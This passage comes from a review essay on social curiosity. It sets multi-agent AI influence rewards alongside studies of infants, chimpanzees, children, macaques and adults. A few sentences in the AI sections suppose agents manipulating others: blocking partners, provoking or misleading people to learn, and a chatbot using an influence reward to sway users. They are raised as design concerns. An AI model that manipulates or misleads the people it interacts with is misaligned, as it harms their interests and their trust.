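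Barkan and Gordon cite simulated learners that developed coordinated hand and eye movements through curiosity alone. Their own agent, which watched a sitcom, came to value faces. But the sitcom never responded to the agent, so the experiment reveals little about what a responsive environment adds.

MIT Media Lab's *Socially Learning Robot* comes closer to the last step. The robot tried out facial expressions on visitors to a street fair at the World Science Festival, using a depth camera to detect faces and how close they were. It learned that people tend not to walk away from a robot that looks sad. Its reward was the number of nearby faces looking at it, which makes its motivation a social drive for attention. The same number of faces would have earned the same reward whether or not the robot learned anything. The result shows that a machine can discover how to hold people's attention,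 but leaves open whether curiosity would have led it to try.

The virtual infants give some support to the idea that the social environment has to respond. They explored their own bodies when the caregiver ignored them and the outside world when it responded. But these were different infants in different homes. The simulations did not show any one infant moving from its body to the balls and then to the caregiver because it had exhausted the earlier stage, and that progression is central to Gordon's argument.

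### A reward for changing what others do

A designer can also reward responsiveness directly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for having a causal influence on one another's actions in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After each step, an agent estimates how its partner would have behaved if the agent had acted differently in the same situation. The agent gets a larger reward when its actual choice made more difference to the partner's behavior.

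Call the influencing agent k and its partner j. Agent j's policy gives a probability for each action it might take next, given what it observes (s_j) and what k has just done (a_k). To find out what j would do without knowing k's choice, the calculation replaces a_k with each alternative action ã, and averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each alternative by how likely k was to choose it:

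p(a_j | s_j) = Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) p(ã | s_j)

The influence is the distance between j's actual probabilities and this average:

influence of k on j = D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Agent k's total reward is a weighted sum of its reward from the game and its influence, summed over all its partners.

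Suppose k moves half the time and stays put otherwise. If k moves, j follows with probability 0.9, and if k stays, j moves with probability only 0.1. On average j moves half the time, so k's choice shifts the probability that j moves from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Either choice earns k a reward of about 0.53 bits. If j ignored k, the reward would be zero. It would also be zero if k always moved, because j's average probability of moving would then already be 0.9. If k moved on only one step in ten, each move would earn about 1.8 bits and each pause almost nothing, for an average of 0.21. An agent with this reward therefore has to vary its own behaviour as well as get others to respond to it.

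Averaged over k's actions, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Jaques and colleagues prove this from the definition of mutual information, in which the influence reward is the term being averaged. They reward each single action rather than the average so that the agent can learn which of its actions made the difference. The result connects their reward to empowerment, an older intrinsic reward for the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its surroundings. Here the surroundings are other agents, so k is rewarded for having power over them.

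Jaques and colleagues tested the reward on groups of five agents in two games where each player is tempted to exploit the rest. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. Each apple is worth one point to the agent that picks it, and the table gives the group's final points. Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's, so they must be able to see one another's rewards.

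| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by the agent itself | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat the game reward alone, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. These scores come from the best settings found in a search. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined curiosity with empowerment in the same two games and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome. That study used a different learning algorithm and did no such search, so the size of the benefit may depend a good deal on tuning.

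In the first version, the program computed influence directly from the partners' policies. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. This helped partners that could not see the apples, because they could tell from its movement whether there was one. In a simpler test, one agent was shut in a box that another could open, and letting it out gave it many more ways to respond. After training, agents with only the game reward never opened the box, while those with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs.

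The influence in these cases was helpful, but the formula would also reward an agent for blocking a doorway or chasing others away from the apples, since that changes their behaviour too. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence could be uncooperative, and suggest that sending it through messages avoids the problem. In their second version, agents exchange symbols with no fixed meaning, which the listener is free to ignore. Since the listener acts only to earn points, it should respond to a message only if doing so helps it. The agents most influenced by messages did tend to score highest, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

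This defence depends on a listener that knows its own interests and meets the speaker repeatedly, so that it stops listening if the speaker lies. Jaques and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed when the two meet only once. Humans also act on messages that don't benefit them, so the same reward would be risky for a chatbot that can influence its users.

### Novelty and partners in a card game

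Other researchers have tried mixing general curiosity with rewards suited to the task. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines curiosity and influence to get groups of agents to explore. Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran study such a mixture in the card game Hanabi, in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind. Hanabi is cooperative, and each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other clues, and a good clue depends on guessing how a teammate will interpret it.

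Jayakody and colleagues combined the game score with a novelty reward, again from random network distillation, and a reward that the agent learned for itself by adjusting it in whatever direction led to better scores. An agent that never scores has no basis for adjusting the learned reward, so they expected novelty to help by leading the agents to their first points. The best mixture gave the score and novelty a weight of 0.495 each and the learned reward 0.01.

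Over ten runs, the mixture of all three had the highest average score. It scored significantly higher than the game score alone (p = 0.013) and the game score with the learned reward (p = 0.011), but not significantly higher than the game score with novelty (p = 0.061), so novelty may account for nearly all of the improvement. The weight on novelty is also hard to interpret as an interest in teammates, because the novelty reward doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar clue from an unfamiliar hand of cards, and all the agents shared the same networks, so each was playing with copies of itself. Jayakody and colleagues say they do not yet know whether the improvement came from better reasoning about teammates.

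### Predicting a partner and affecting one

*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reward for predicting what other agents believe. Interacting with a partner can raise both this reward and the influence reward, because it gives an agent more chances to learn about the partner and to affect it. But the two rewards favour different behaviour once the agent understands the partner well, or when the partner ignores the agent.

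If the adult in the garden were practising the violin and ignoring the learner, a reward for learning progress would keep the learner listening for as long as it was discovering patterns in the music, while the influence reward would be zero throughout. If the adult instead jumped every time the learner raised an arm, and at no other time, a learner rewarded for learning progress would soon master this rule, earn nothing more from it and try something else. With the influence reward, the learner would earn a full bit at every step by raising its arm half the time, and it could keep the adult jumping for ever.

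The influence reward is therefore a social drive, and it need not fade as the agent becomes familiar with its partner. The agent uses knowledge of its partner as a tool for estimating its influence. In the third version of their method, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent its own model of the others for this purpose, trained to predict their next actions. The model only has to be good at predicting how others react to the agent. If it exaggerates how much they respond, the agent will reward itself for influence it does not have.

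Rewards for prediction also have failings, which depend on what the designer rewards. Nguyen, Le and colleagues point out in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training* that an agent trying to predict its surroundings accurately may go where there is nobody, because an empty room is easy to predict. An agent that cannot leave might instead encourage its partner to become more predictable. In the paper's experiments, giving an agent the task of modelling others did not lead it to meet them more often.

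Their remedy is to reward the agent for having others in view. The reward grows when the agent predicts the others' actions badly or when its own score drops. Agents with this reward met others more often and predicted them better. The size of the reward still depends on prediction error, so a partner that acted at random could bring back the white-noise problem.

A learner rewarded for learning progress avoids getting stuck in an empty room or with a partner who acts randomly, but it won't necessarily leave people alone. The virtual infant pointed at things because pointing brought new events to learn from, and a more capable learner might experiment on people by provoking, teasing or misleading them for the same reason. Unlike an influence-seeking agent, it gains nothing from a reaction it can already predict.

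To check whether an AI has learned about people or only how to influence them, a designer can ask it to predict what they do when it is not involved. If it has learned only how to influence them, its predictions should be accurate when it is acting on them and poor when it is only watching.

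## Infants: built-in attention to faces and attention to what can be learned

The agents in Kim and colleagues' virtual room followed learning progress because their designers rewarded them for it, but researchers have to infer what human infants find rewarding from what they look at and when they look away. Following learning progress might also explain infants' early interest in people, although newborns turn towards faces within hours of birth, which leaves them very little time to discover that people are good to learn from.

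### A toy that may or may not be in the box

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened and closed every two seconds, and either held a toy or was empty. Some toys appeared almost every time, some hardly ever, and others about half the time. When the infant looked away for a full second, a new box with a new toy replaced the old one.

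To measure how surprising each opening was, the team used an ideal learner, a statistical model that counts past outcomes and turns the counts into probabilities. The counts start at one full box and one empty one, so after ten openings with the toy present, the model assigns a probability of 11/12 to seeing the toy again. The surprise of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. Seeing the toy again would carry 0.13 bits of surprise, and finding the box empty would carry 3.6 bits.

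Infants tended to look away from events with very low or very high surprise. They were most likely to keep watching at about 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a probability of 42%. An event one standard deviation from the average surprise was only 5% more likely to make an infant look away than an average event (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys popping out of three boxes, and such an event was 43% more likely to make them look away when the model accounted for the order of events.

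Novelty alone does not explain this pattern. Every box and toy was new, and the analysis controlled for how long a sequence had run and, in the second experiment, for whether a toy was appearing for the first time. The pattern is also evidence against a reward for prediction error, because such a reward would have kept infants watching at the most surprising events.

But a preference for middling surprise does not show that infants follow learning progress, because of the coin-toss problem. A toy that is present at random half the time gives about one bit of surprise at every opening, close to the level the infants liked best, even when there is nothing left to learn about it.

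### Looking away when learning stops

Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) measured learning more directly in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*. They showed 50 eight-month-olds a shape, such as a star, that appeared in the middle of a screen and then reappeared in one of four places around it. In each sequence of up to 15 rounds, the shape reappeared in one favoured place 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. If the infant looked away for more than a second, the sequence ended, and the next one began when the infant looked back.

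Here too an ideal learner kept count. From its probabilities the team calculated the surprise of each event, the predictability of the sequence so far, and the information gain, which is how much the event changed the learner's probabilities. Information gain is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Jaques and colleagues used for influence. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, which uses the same kind of task, gives the formula as:

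information gain = Σ_x P_t(x) log [ P_t(x) / P_{t−1}(x) ]

The sum runs over the four places x, and P_{t−1} and P_t are the probabilities before and after round t. The learner starts as if it had seen the shape once in each place. Applying the formula to three possible events shows how surprise and information gain differ.

| Event | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The shape's first appearance, in any place | 2.00 | 0.078 |
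| Top left again, after ten times in a row there | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Bottom right, after ten times in a row at top left | 3.81 | 0.034 |

The shape's move to the bottom right is almost twice as surprising as its first appearance, but it changes the learner's probabilities less than half as much, because the learner already has plenty of evidence about where the shape usually goes.

Infants kept watching while there was information to gain and tended to look away when there was little left. Surprise and predictability also affected their looking, but less. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 infants who had done the same task, some of them from the original study. These infants also looked longer when an event was more informative, and surprise had no significant effect. Unlike in the original study,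 predictability did have an effect, and infants looked longer in the less predictable sequences. *Individual differences in infants' cognitive abilities underlying learning*, a thesis by Rietvelt (2020), fitted a different statistical model to 70 infants, including the original ones. The data favoured an effect of learning progress by about 17 to 1 and no linear effect of surprise by about 6 to 1. All three analyses linked looking to how much infants could learn, but they share infants and a laboratory, so they are not independent replications.

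The task is also a limited test of learning progress. Every sequence had a favoured place, so infants never saw a purely random sequence that they could abandon. Information gain is also not quite the same as a fall in prediction error, because it counts any change in the learner's probabilities, including one that makes its next prediction worse. Researchers disagree about how to define learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) criticise the formula in a review by Poli and colleagues and propose one that uses absolute values. They say new experiments are needed to tell the interpretations apart.

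In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) pooled 76 studies of how 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months reason about objects and minds. Infants' looking depended both on how new an event looked and on how new it was conceptually, so learning progress is at most one of several things that guide where infants look.

### Adults and a task that nobody can learn

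Unlike the infant task, the task in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) included a random option. In the study, 382 adults played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. In the next, they differed in two features, only one of which mattered. In the third, the answer depended on a combination of two features, and in the fourth it was random.

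After 15 practice turns with each family, players had 250 turns to spend as they liked, for a flat payment of one dollar. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play however they wanted. For each player, the team then estimated how two things affected the appeal of a family:

appeal = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × learning progress

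Recent accuracy is the number of correct answers in the last 15 guesses for that family, and learning progress is the change in accuracy from the earlier to the later of those guesses. A player with a negative w₁ seeks out families that produce errors, and a player with a positive w₂ seeks out families on which accuracy is improving. The formula with both terms outperformed formulas with only one term for 71% of the players with instructions to learn and 74% of the others. Both terms still mattered when the team added a measure of each family's familiarity, so novelty does not account for the result.

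Nevertheless, the players who were trying to learn spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Players with no such instruction spent 23% of their turns on it and preferred the easiest family. Trying to learn evidently led many people into the white-noise problem. Players who mainly followed learning progress were less prone to it, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out errors.

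The average weight on learning progress was only slightly above zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06), with a standard deviation of more than 0.6, so a large share of players must have had a negative weight. Learning progress helps to predict what most people choose, but not everyone seeks it. A later study by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), found more straightforward support for its role. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there. When they moved, they considered both how much they expected to learn in the next environment and how new it looked.

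These studies make it likely that learning progress affects what humans attend to from the first year of life. They provide much less evidence about why infants are interested in people, because the infants watched toys and shapes. Kidd and colleagues chose such neutral things on purpose, and showed a laughing baby to bring an infant's eyes back to the screen between boxes.

### Faces in the first hours of life

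A few hours after birth, newborns follow a moving pattern with two blobs for eyes above a third for a mouth. They follow it better than a blank shape or the same features scrambled or upside down, according to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of newborn animals' abilities. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns also prefer open eyes to closed ones, a direct gaze to an averted one, and their mother's face to a stranger's.

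Newborns must have learned to prefer their mother, so they evidently learn something about faces very quickly. This strengthens the objection that their preference for face-like patterns might also come from experience, since newborns in these studies have nearly always seen faces already. That objection prompted the experiments in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. One answer is to test animals that have never seen a face. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises also prefer face-like patterns under these conditions. The tortoises complicate the usual evolutionary explanation, that the bias draws the young towards their carers, because tortoises generally don't care for their hatchlings.

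John Morton and Mark Johnson's 1991 two-process theory explains how such a bias could lead to expert knowledge of faces. They proposed that newborns have a crude face detector, Conspec, in the evolutionarily older parts of the brain beneath the cortex. It responds to the rough arrangement of a face and makes the infant look. A second system in the cortex, Conlern, then learns from the faces the infant looks at and comes to recognise individual people. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes more recent versions of the theory, which give eye contact a central role in rapid face detection.

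*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques that spent their first year with keepers who always wore masks. Brain scans showed that the monkeys developed specialised regions for hands and bodies but none for faces. The preference for faces can exist without any experience of them, as the chicks and tortoises show, but the specialised brain regions seem to depend on that experience.

The preference also changes with age. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that, in tests with still pictures, newborns prefer faces, most studies find no preference between one and three months, and a reliable preference returns after about three and a half months. A handover from one system to the other would explain the gap. The paper suggests another explanation, that very young infants vary so much in alertness that experiments may miss an existing preference.

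Other researchers doubt that newborns have a face detector. A face has more features in its upper half than its lower half, and newborns also like top-heavy patterns that look nothing like faces, so they may be drawn to faces by a general preference for top-heaviness. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* contrasts explanations of this kind with Morton and Johnson's. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) mentions another possibility, that the preference for faces is a by-product of how the two eyes develop to work together. The evidence on top-heaviness is mixed, since *Origins of Knowledge* lists top-heavy patterns among those that newborns follow less well than faces.

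The dispute doesn't matter much for the general-curiosity account, because neither a preference for top-heavy patterns nor a preference for faces is a reward for learning, and either would lead the infant to look at a parent's face many times a day. If the sceptics are right, though, a designer could give a machine a useful bias towards people without including any description of a person, by making it favour a simple feature that people have and most other things in its surroundings lack.

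### Bodies in motion

Newborns' interest in how living things move is less well established. Experimenters attach lights to the joints of a moving person or animal and film only the lights. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, showed such films to chicks that had hatched in the dark. The chicks approached lights that moved like a cat as readily as lights that moved like a hen. Even this crude bias could help a chick, since the first moving animal it meets is usually its mother.

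Two-day-old infants prefer moving points of light that depict a walking hen to a rigidly moving object, and to the same hen upside down. But when researchers scramble the positions of the points without changing how each one moves, newborns show no preference between the scrambled hen and the intact one. They may therefore be responding to how individual points move rather than to a body. *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reviews these results.

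Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), however, found in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions* that newborns looked longer at a single point of light when it broke a law of human movement than when it obeyed it. They suggest that the newborns were surprised, which would mean that they already had some expectation about how living things move. Looking time is ambiguous throughout infant research because an infant may look longer at something it likes or at something it did not expect.

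Nagai (2015) proposed an explanation for older infants that is closer to curiosity. In this account, infants prefer a moderate prediction error, and they get better at predicting movement as their own bodies develop. Films of crawling and walking would then become interesting at different ages, when each is neither too hard nor too easy to predict. This explanation doesn't assume a special interest in bodies, but it rewards a level of error instead of progress, so an infant could stay interested in random events such as coin tosses without learning to predict them.

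### A bias to start with and learning to continue

The two bodies of evidence together suggest that a crude inborn bias makes newborns look at people, and that learning progress then keeps them looking because people have many learnable patterns. Kidd and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that infants have a few inborn biases towards things like faces and speech, but argue that evolution is too slow to provide one for everything an infant has to learn about, so infants also need a general way of allocating attention.

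This would make the infant's task easier than it was for Doyle and colleagues' virtual infant, which had to discover by trial and error that pointing at things made the caregiver play. De Boer and colleagues suggest how curiosity could then reinforce itself. Infants who were more sensitive to information tended to score higher on verbal tests at three and a half, perhaps because curious infants prompt their parents to talk to them more. The evidence is thin, because the verbal result came from an exploratory analysis, and the link with overall IQ appeared when the team fitted curves to the data but not in the planned straight-line analysis.

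To test the compromise, experimenters would have to vary how much infants can learn from a person. They could let infants watch a woman who reaches for one of four toys on each turn, and a mechanical arm that does the same with the same probabilities. If the compromise is right, infants should look at the woman first but lose interest in both at the same rate as there is less left to learn. If they kept watching the woman long after her behaviour had become predictable, that would count against the compromise and suggest a social drive, with a reward for her company or attention. If they watched her longer than the arm only while there was something to learn, their curiosity itself would be biased towards people.

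The study would need to account for the woman's facial expressions, since infants could learn from them as well as from her reaching. Keeping her face still would remove that source of information, but an adult's motionless face can distress infants. This distress is a hint that infants want more from people than information, because a face that had merely stopped being informative should only bore them.

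If newborns who paid little attention to faces became as interested in people as other infants, and just as quickly, that would also count against the first half of the compromise, because it would mean the inborn bias probably doesn't start the process.

Recent studies with social stimuli have not varied learnability in this way. In *Pupil responses to social stimuli are associated with adaptive behaviors* (2025), infants looked more at a film of a woman speaking to them than at a pixelated version of it. But pixelation removes both the face and the patterns an infant could learn, so either a social drive or learning progress would produce this result. In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth* (2026), Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues showed 130 newborns a smiling face beside a row of swinging pendulum balls. They matched the two films for size and roughly for speed, but the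 balls follow a simple mechanical rule and the face does not, so the films still differ in how much there is to learn.

Infants' interest in people may also be more than one thing. *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures* (2026) found that different tests of social attention do not agree. An infant who picks out the face among several objects will not necessarily score high on another test. A study that uses only one measure could therefore find evidence for learning progress, or for a social drive, when another measure would not.

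### Autism as disputed evidence

If interest in people depends on a separate social drive, some people might have a weaker one while their general curiosity is unaffected. Coralie Chevallier and colleagues set out roughly this idea in 2012 as the social motivation theory of autism. They argued that autistic children find social contact less rewarding from early in life, pay less attention to people and so miss chances to learn about them.

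*Difference in Visual Social Predispositions Between Newborns at Low- and High-risk for Autism* compares the two groups' attention to face-like patterns, gaze and biological motion. The differences it reports could fit the theory, but high risk is not a diagnosis, and a newborn who looks less at a face-like pattern does not necessarily find people less rewarding. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) links autistic traits to more effective exploration in a learning game. The theory would predict good general curiosity alongside a weak social drive, but the game did not test interest in people.

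Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar disputed the theory's starting point in 2019, arguing that researchers had mistaken unusual behaviour for a lack of interest in people. Many autistic people say they want friends and company, and some say they avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable or makes it harder to listen. Even when an autistic child pays less attention to people, a weak social drive is only one possible cause. A child driven purely by learning progress would also turn away from faces and voices if the child found them overwhelming or hard to predict.

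## Children and chimpanzees who chose to watch others interact

Infants give up almost nothing by looking at a screen, so researchers can learn from their gaze what holds their attention but not how much they want to look. Older children and chimpanzees can open doors and pass up food, and in *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, Lewis, Ritov and colleagues (2025) tested whether they would do so to watch others interact.

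The chimpanzees were 27 adults, aged 17 to 40, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. The children were 94 four- to six-year-olds from the San Francisco Bay Area, with about a third in each of three experiments. Both species used the same apparatus, two wooden boxes about a metre and a half apart. Each box had a sliding door that the viewer had to lift, and in most trials each held a tablet playing a video. The experimenter held up the tablets before putting them in, so the viewer had already glimpsed what was on them. Chimpanzees then had a minute to open either box, both or neither, and children had 30 seconds.

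In the first experiment, one tablet showed two individuals playing, grooming, fighting or caring for one another, and the other showed one individual acting alone. Lewis and colleagues made the solo videos by editing one individual out of the paired videos, and they replaced the sound in both with forest noise. The chimpanzees saw companions from the sanctuary, while the children saw children they did not know.

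Chimpanzees watched the pairs for an average of 7.0 seconds and the single animals for 4.2 (p = 0.001). Children watched the pairs for 14.0 seconds and the single children for 9.7 (p = 0.038). The chimpanzees ignored both boxes for most of the minute and opened each about equally often, so their preference showed mainly in how long they kept looking. But as the trials went on, they became more likely to open the pair's box first.

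### Choosing between a video and a reward

The second experiment tested whether the chimpanzees and children would give up rewards to watch. One box now held a dispenser, which gave 16 of the chimpanzees one or two jackfruit seeds every 15 seconds and gave the children marbles. The tablet in the other box showed the chimpanzees either a fight between animals they knew, with the original sound, or a blank screen with no sound. It showed the children either an interaction or a child alone. The table gives the average number of seconds viewers spent away from the reward box.

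| Viewers | Interaction on the tablet | Comparison | What the comparison was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees (60-second trials) | 40.3 | 35.1 | Blank tablet |
| Four-year-olds (30-second trials) | 11.8 | 7.7 | One child |
| Five- and six-year-olds (30-second trials) | 10.3 | 16.1 | One child |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that male chimpanzees and younger children will probably "pay for gossip". For the chimpanzees, a blank tablet is a weak comparison, because any noisy video might have drawn them away from the food. The females' behaviour is also hard to interpret as curiosity. Males spent 7.6 seconds at the tablet when it showed a fight and 1.7 seconds when it was blank, but females spent slightly less time there during the fights than when it was blank. Yet the analysis found no sign that the sexes differed in how much longer the fights kept them away from the food. The sound of a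 fight may have made the females wary. It is also unclear whether the chimpanzees gave up any food to watch, since one that watched for ten seconds between deliveries might not have lost a single seed.

The comparison was better for the children, but the two age groups showed opposite preferences. Four-year-olds gave up more time with the marbles to see an interaction, while older children gave up more to see a child alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest that social information may be especially rewarding for younger children. That would explain why older children preferred interactions less strongly, but not why their preference reversed, especially as children in the first experiment preferred interactions overall. If the editing left any trace of the missing partner, perhaps the older children wondered why a child was acting as if someone else were there.

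### The evolutionary explanation

Lewis and colleagues think social curiosity evolved because it helps an animal choose partners, avoid dangerous individuals and keep track of relationships in its group. A chimpanzee that sees one companion attack another can learn to be wary of the attacker without being attacked itself.

The experiments test the role of danger most directly. If avoiding harm is important, viewers should prefer hostile scenes to friendly ones, and Lewis and colleagues predicted that they would. In the third experiment, 25 chimpanzees watched fights for 4.4 seconds and friendly scenes for 3.8, not a significant difference (p = 0.43). Among the children, four-year-old boys watched the friendly scenes longer, while boys of five and six watched the hostile ones longer. Girls tended to move towards friendly scenes with age, though not quite significantly (p = 0.067). These patterns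 come from dividing 32 children by both sex and age, so they need repeating with a larger group. Adults may be closer to the prediction, since *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* reports this curiosity in adults.

Viewers looked longer at pairs, which fits the idea that they were tracking relationships, but they never had to use what they saw. Lewis and colleagues also did not vary whether the animals on screen were the viewer's relatives, friends or superiors, which a test of partner choice would require. In a more direct test, a chimpanzee would watch one animal share food and another refuse, and researchers would record which of them it then approached.

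Even a successful test of this kind would not show whether the viewer was curious about the others, enjoyed seeing company or was learning a skill. *Adolescent Chimpanzees Learn to Feed and Groom by Watching Others* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes a nine-year study of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Adolescents, especially females, paid close attention to others grooming, but they may simply have been learning how to groom.

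### Whether general curiosity would be enough

Lewis and colleagues made the single-animal videos from the paired ones, so the two kinds shared settings, activities and some animals. But the paired videos had more movement and more to learn, because an observer could see how each chimpanzee reacted to the other as well as how each behaved. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their viewers may have a specific drive to learn about interactions or may just prefer whatever contains more information. A learner like the γ-Progress agent might also have watched the pairs for longer.

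The videos also differed in novelty, at least for the children, who saw two strangers in one video and only one in the other. The chimpanzees knew the animals on screen, so for them the novelty came more from what the animals did.

Experimenters could separate these explanations by filming two chimpanzees separately and placing them side by side in one video. This would keep the number of bodies and the amount of movement the same but remove the relationship. If viewers still preferred real interactions, the relationship must matter, though perhaps only because it makes each animal's next move easier to learn. A video of two machine parts that react to each other would help test that possibility. Lewis and colleagues cite earlier work that comes close to the side-by-side comparison. Young infants look more at pictures of two people facing away from each other, but as children grow they come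 to prefer pairs who face each other, as do juvenile macaques.

The experiment on pairs also could not show whether chimpanzees prefer other chimpanzees to other things they could learn about, because a chimpanzee appeared in both boxes. In *Are conspecific social videos rewarding to chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)?* (2021), Mulholland, Neal Webb and colleagues made that comparison with 85 captive chimpanzees in Texas. The chimpanzees could touch a green circle on a screen to start a 15-second video. In some sessions the videos showed chimpanzees, and in others they showed moving scenery, vehicles, humans or other animals.

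The chimpanzees touched the circle about 50% more often for videos of their own species. Chimpanzees that had never used the screen averaged 10.5 touches in the sessions with chimpanzee videos and 7.2 in the other sessions. In a later experiment with still pictures, 41 of the animals looked at more of the pictures of chimpanzees, but they did not touch the circle significantly more often to see them. Mulholland and colleagues think their results support the social motivation theory, which Chevallier and colleagues had applied to autism. But they did not match the videos for learnability either, and a chimpanzee may be able to predict other chimpanzees far better than traffic.

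The number of touches fell from one session to the next for both kinds of video. Mulholland and colleagues had expected the more rewarding videos to lose their appeal more slowly. A reward for learning would make interest fade like this, but each session used only ten clips, which the program repeated for as long as the animals kept requesting more, so even an animal with a strong social drive might tire of them.

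### Monkeys that paid in juice

Juice measures the value of seeing something more exactly than time spent away from a box does. In *Monkeys Pay Per View*, Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) let thirsty male rhesus macaques choose between two targets by looking at them. One target gave juice, and the other gave juice and a brief view of a picture. The researchers varied the amounts of juice to find the point at which a monkey chose both targets equally often. If a monkey does so when the picture comes with 145 milliseconds of juice and the other target gives 155, the picture is worth 10 milliseconds of juice to that monkey.

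All four monkeys in the study gave up juice to see the hindquarters of females or the faces of high-status monkeys. They needed extra juice to look at low-status faces. They valued the first two kinds of picture about 10% more than the low-status faces, relative to the average amount of juice on offer. The pictures' brightness, contrast, size and redness did not predict the monkeys' choices. In the first of two experiments, neither of the two monkeys tested valued pictures of monkeys in general more than a plain grey square.

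This is hard to reconcile with a reward for learning. Each set contained only about 15 to 20 pictures of animals the monkeys already knew, and a monkey might make 150 choices in a row with the same set, so there could not have been much left to discover. There is also no obvious reason why a high-status face should be easier to learn from than a low-status one. Deaner and colleagues interpret the monkeys' choices as reflecting the value of information that would guide behaviour in the wild, where a powerful male or a fertile female matters a great deal. If so, evolution seems to have attached the reward to the kind of individual being watched, whether or not the viewer learns anything. That is closer to a social drive than to curiosity, and a machine designed with the same reward would watch powerful individuals and neglect everyone else.

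The study also gives a reason to be cautious about treating looking time, which Lewis and colleagues relied on, as a measure of how much an animal wants to see something. The monkeys gave up more to see high-status faces but did not look at them any longer than at low-status ones. Deaner and colleagues suggest this is because a long stare is a threat among macaques.

Other attempts to use social pictures or videos as rewards have had mixed results. Mulholland and colleagues review one experiment in which bonnet macaques chose videos of other monkeys over food, and another in which only two macaques learned to press a lever for such videos. In *The use of preferred social stimuli as rewards for rhesus macaques*, three of four monkeys preferred looking at faces or hindquarters, but the fourth preferred scrambled versions of the pictures. Each study included so few animals that it is hard to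 tell how common a preference for social images is.

### Curiosity and gossip in adults

Most research on social curiosity in human adults relies on questionnaires. In *Social Curiosity and Gossip*, Hartung and Renner (2013) surveyed 370 people aged 16 to 77, 218 from English-speaking countries and 152 from German-speaking ones. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a four-point scale. Ten statements measured social curiosity, including both open interest in others and covert methods, such as "When on the train, I like listening to other people's conversations." Another 24 covered four purposes of talking about others: information, friendship, influence and entertainment.

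Hartung and Renner propose that social curiosity has three functions: it gives people information to learn from, helps them form bonds, and makes their social world more predictable and easier to control. To support the third, they cite an experiment in which people recently deprived of control asked for more revealing information about someone they were about to interview. Their own survey measured how curious people said they were but did not ask what they gained from being curious, so it did not test the three functions directly.

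Researchers usually define gossip as evaluative talk about people who are absent. Hartung and Renner regard it as one way to satisfy social curiosity, alongside asking questions and eavesdropping, but people also gossip for fun. In their data, social curiosity and the tendency to gossip had a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A statistical model that treated them as separate but related traits fitted the answers better than one that treated them as a single trait, though only slightly on one common index of fit (0.85 versus 0.83).

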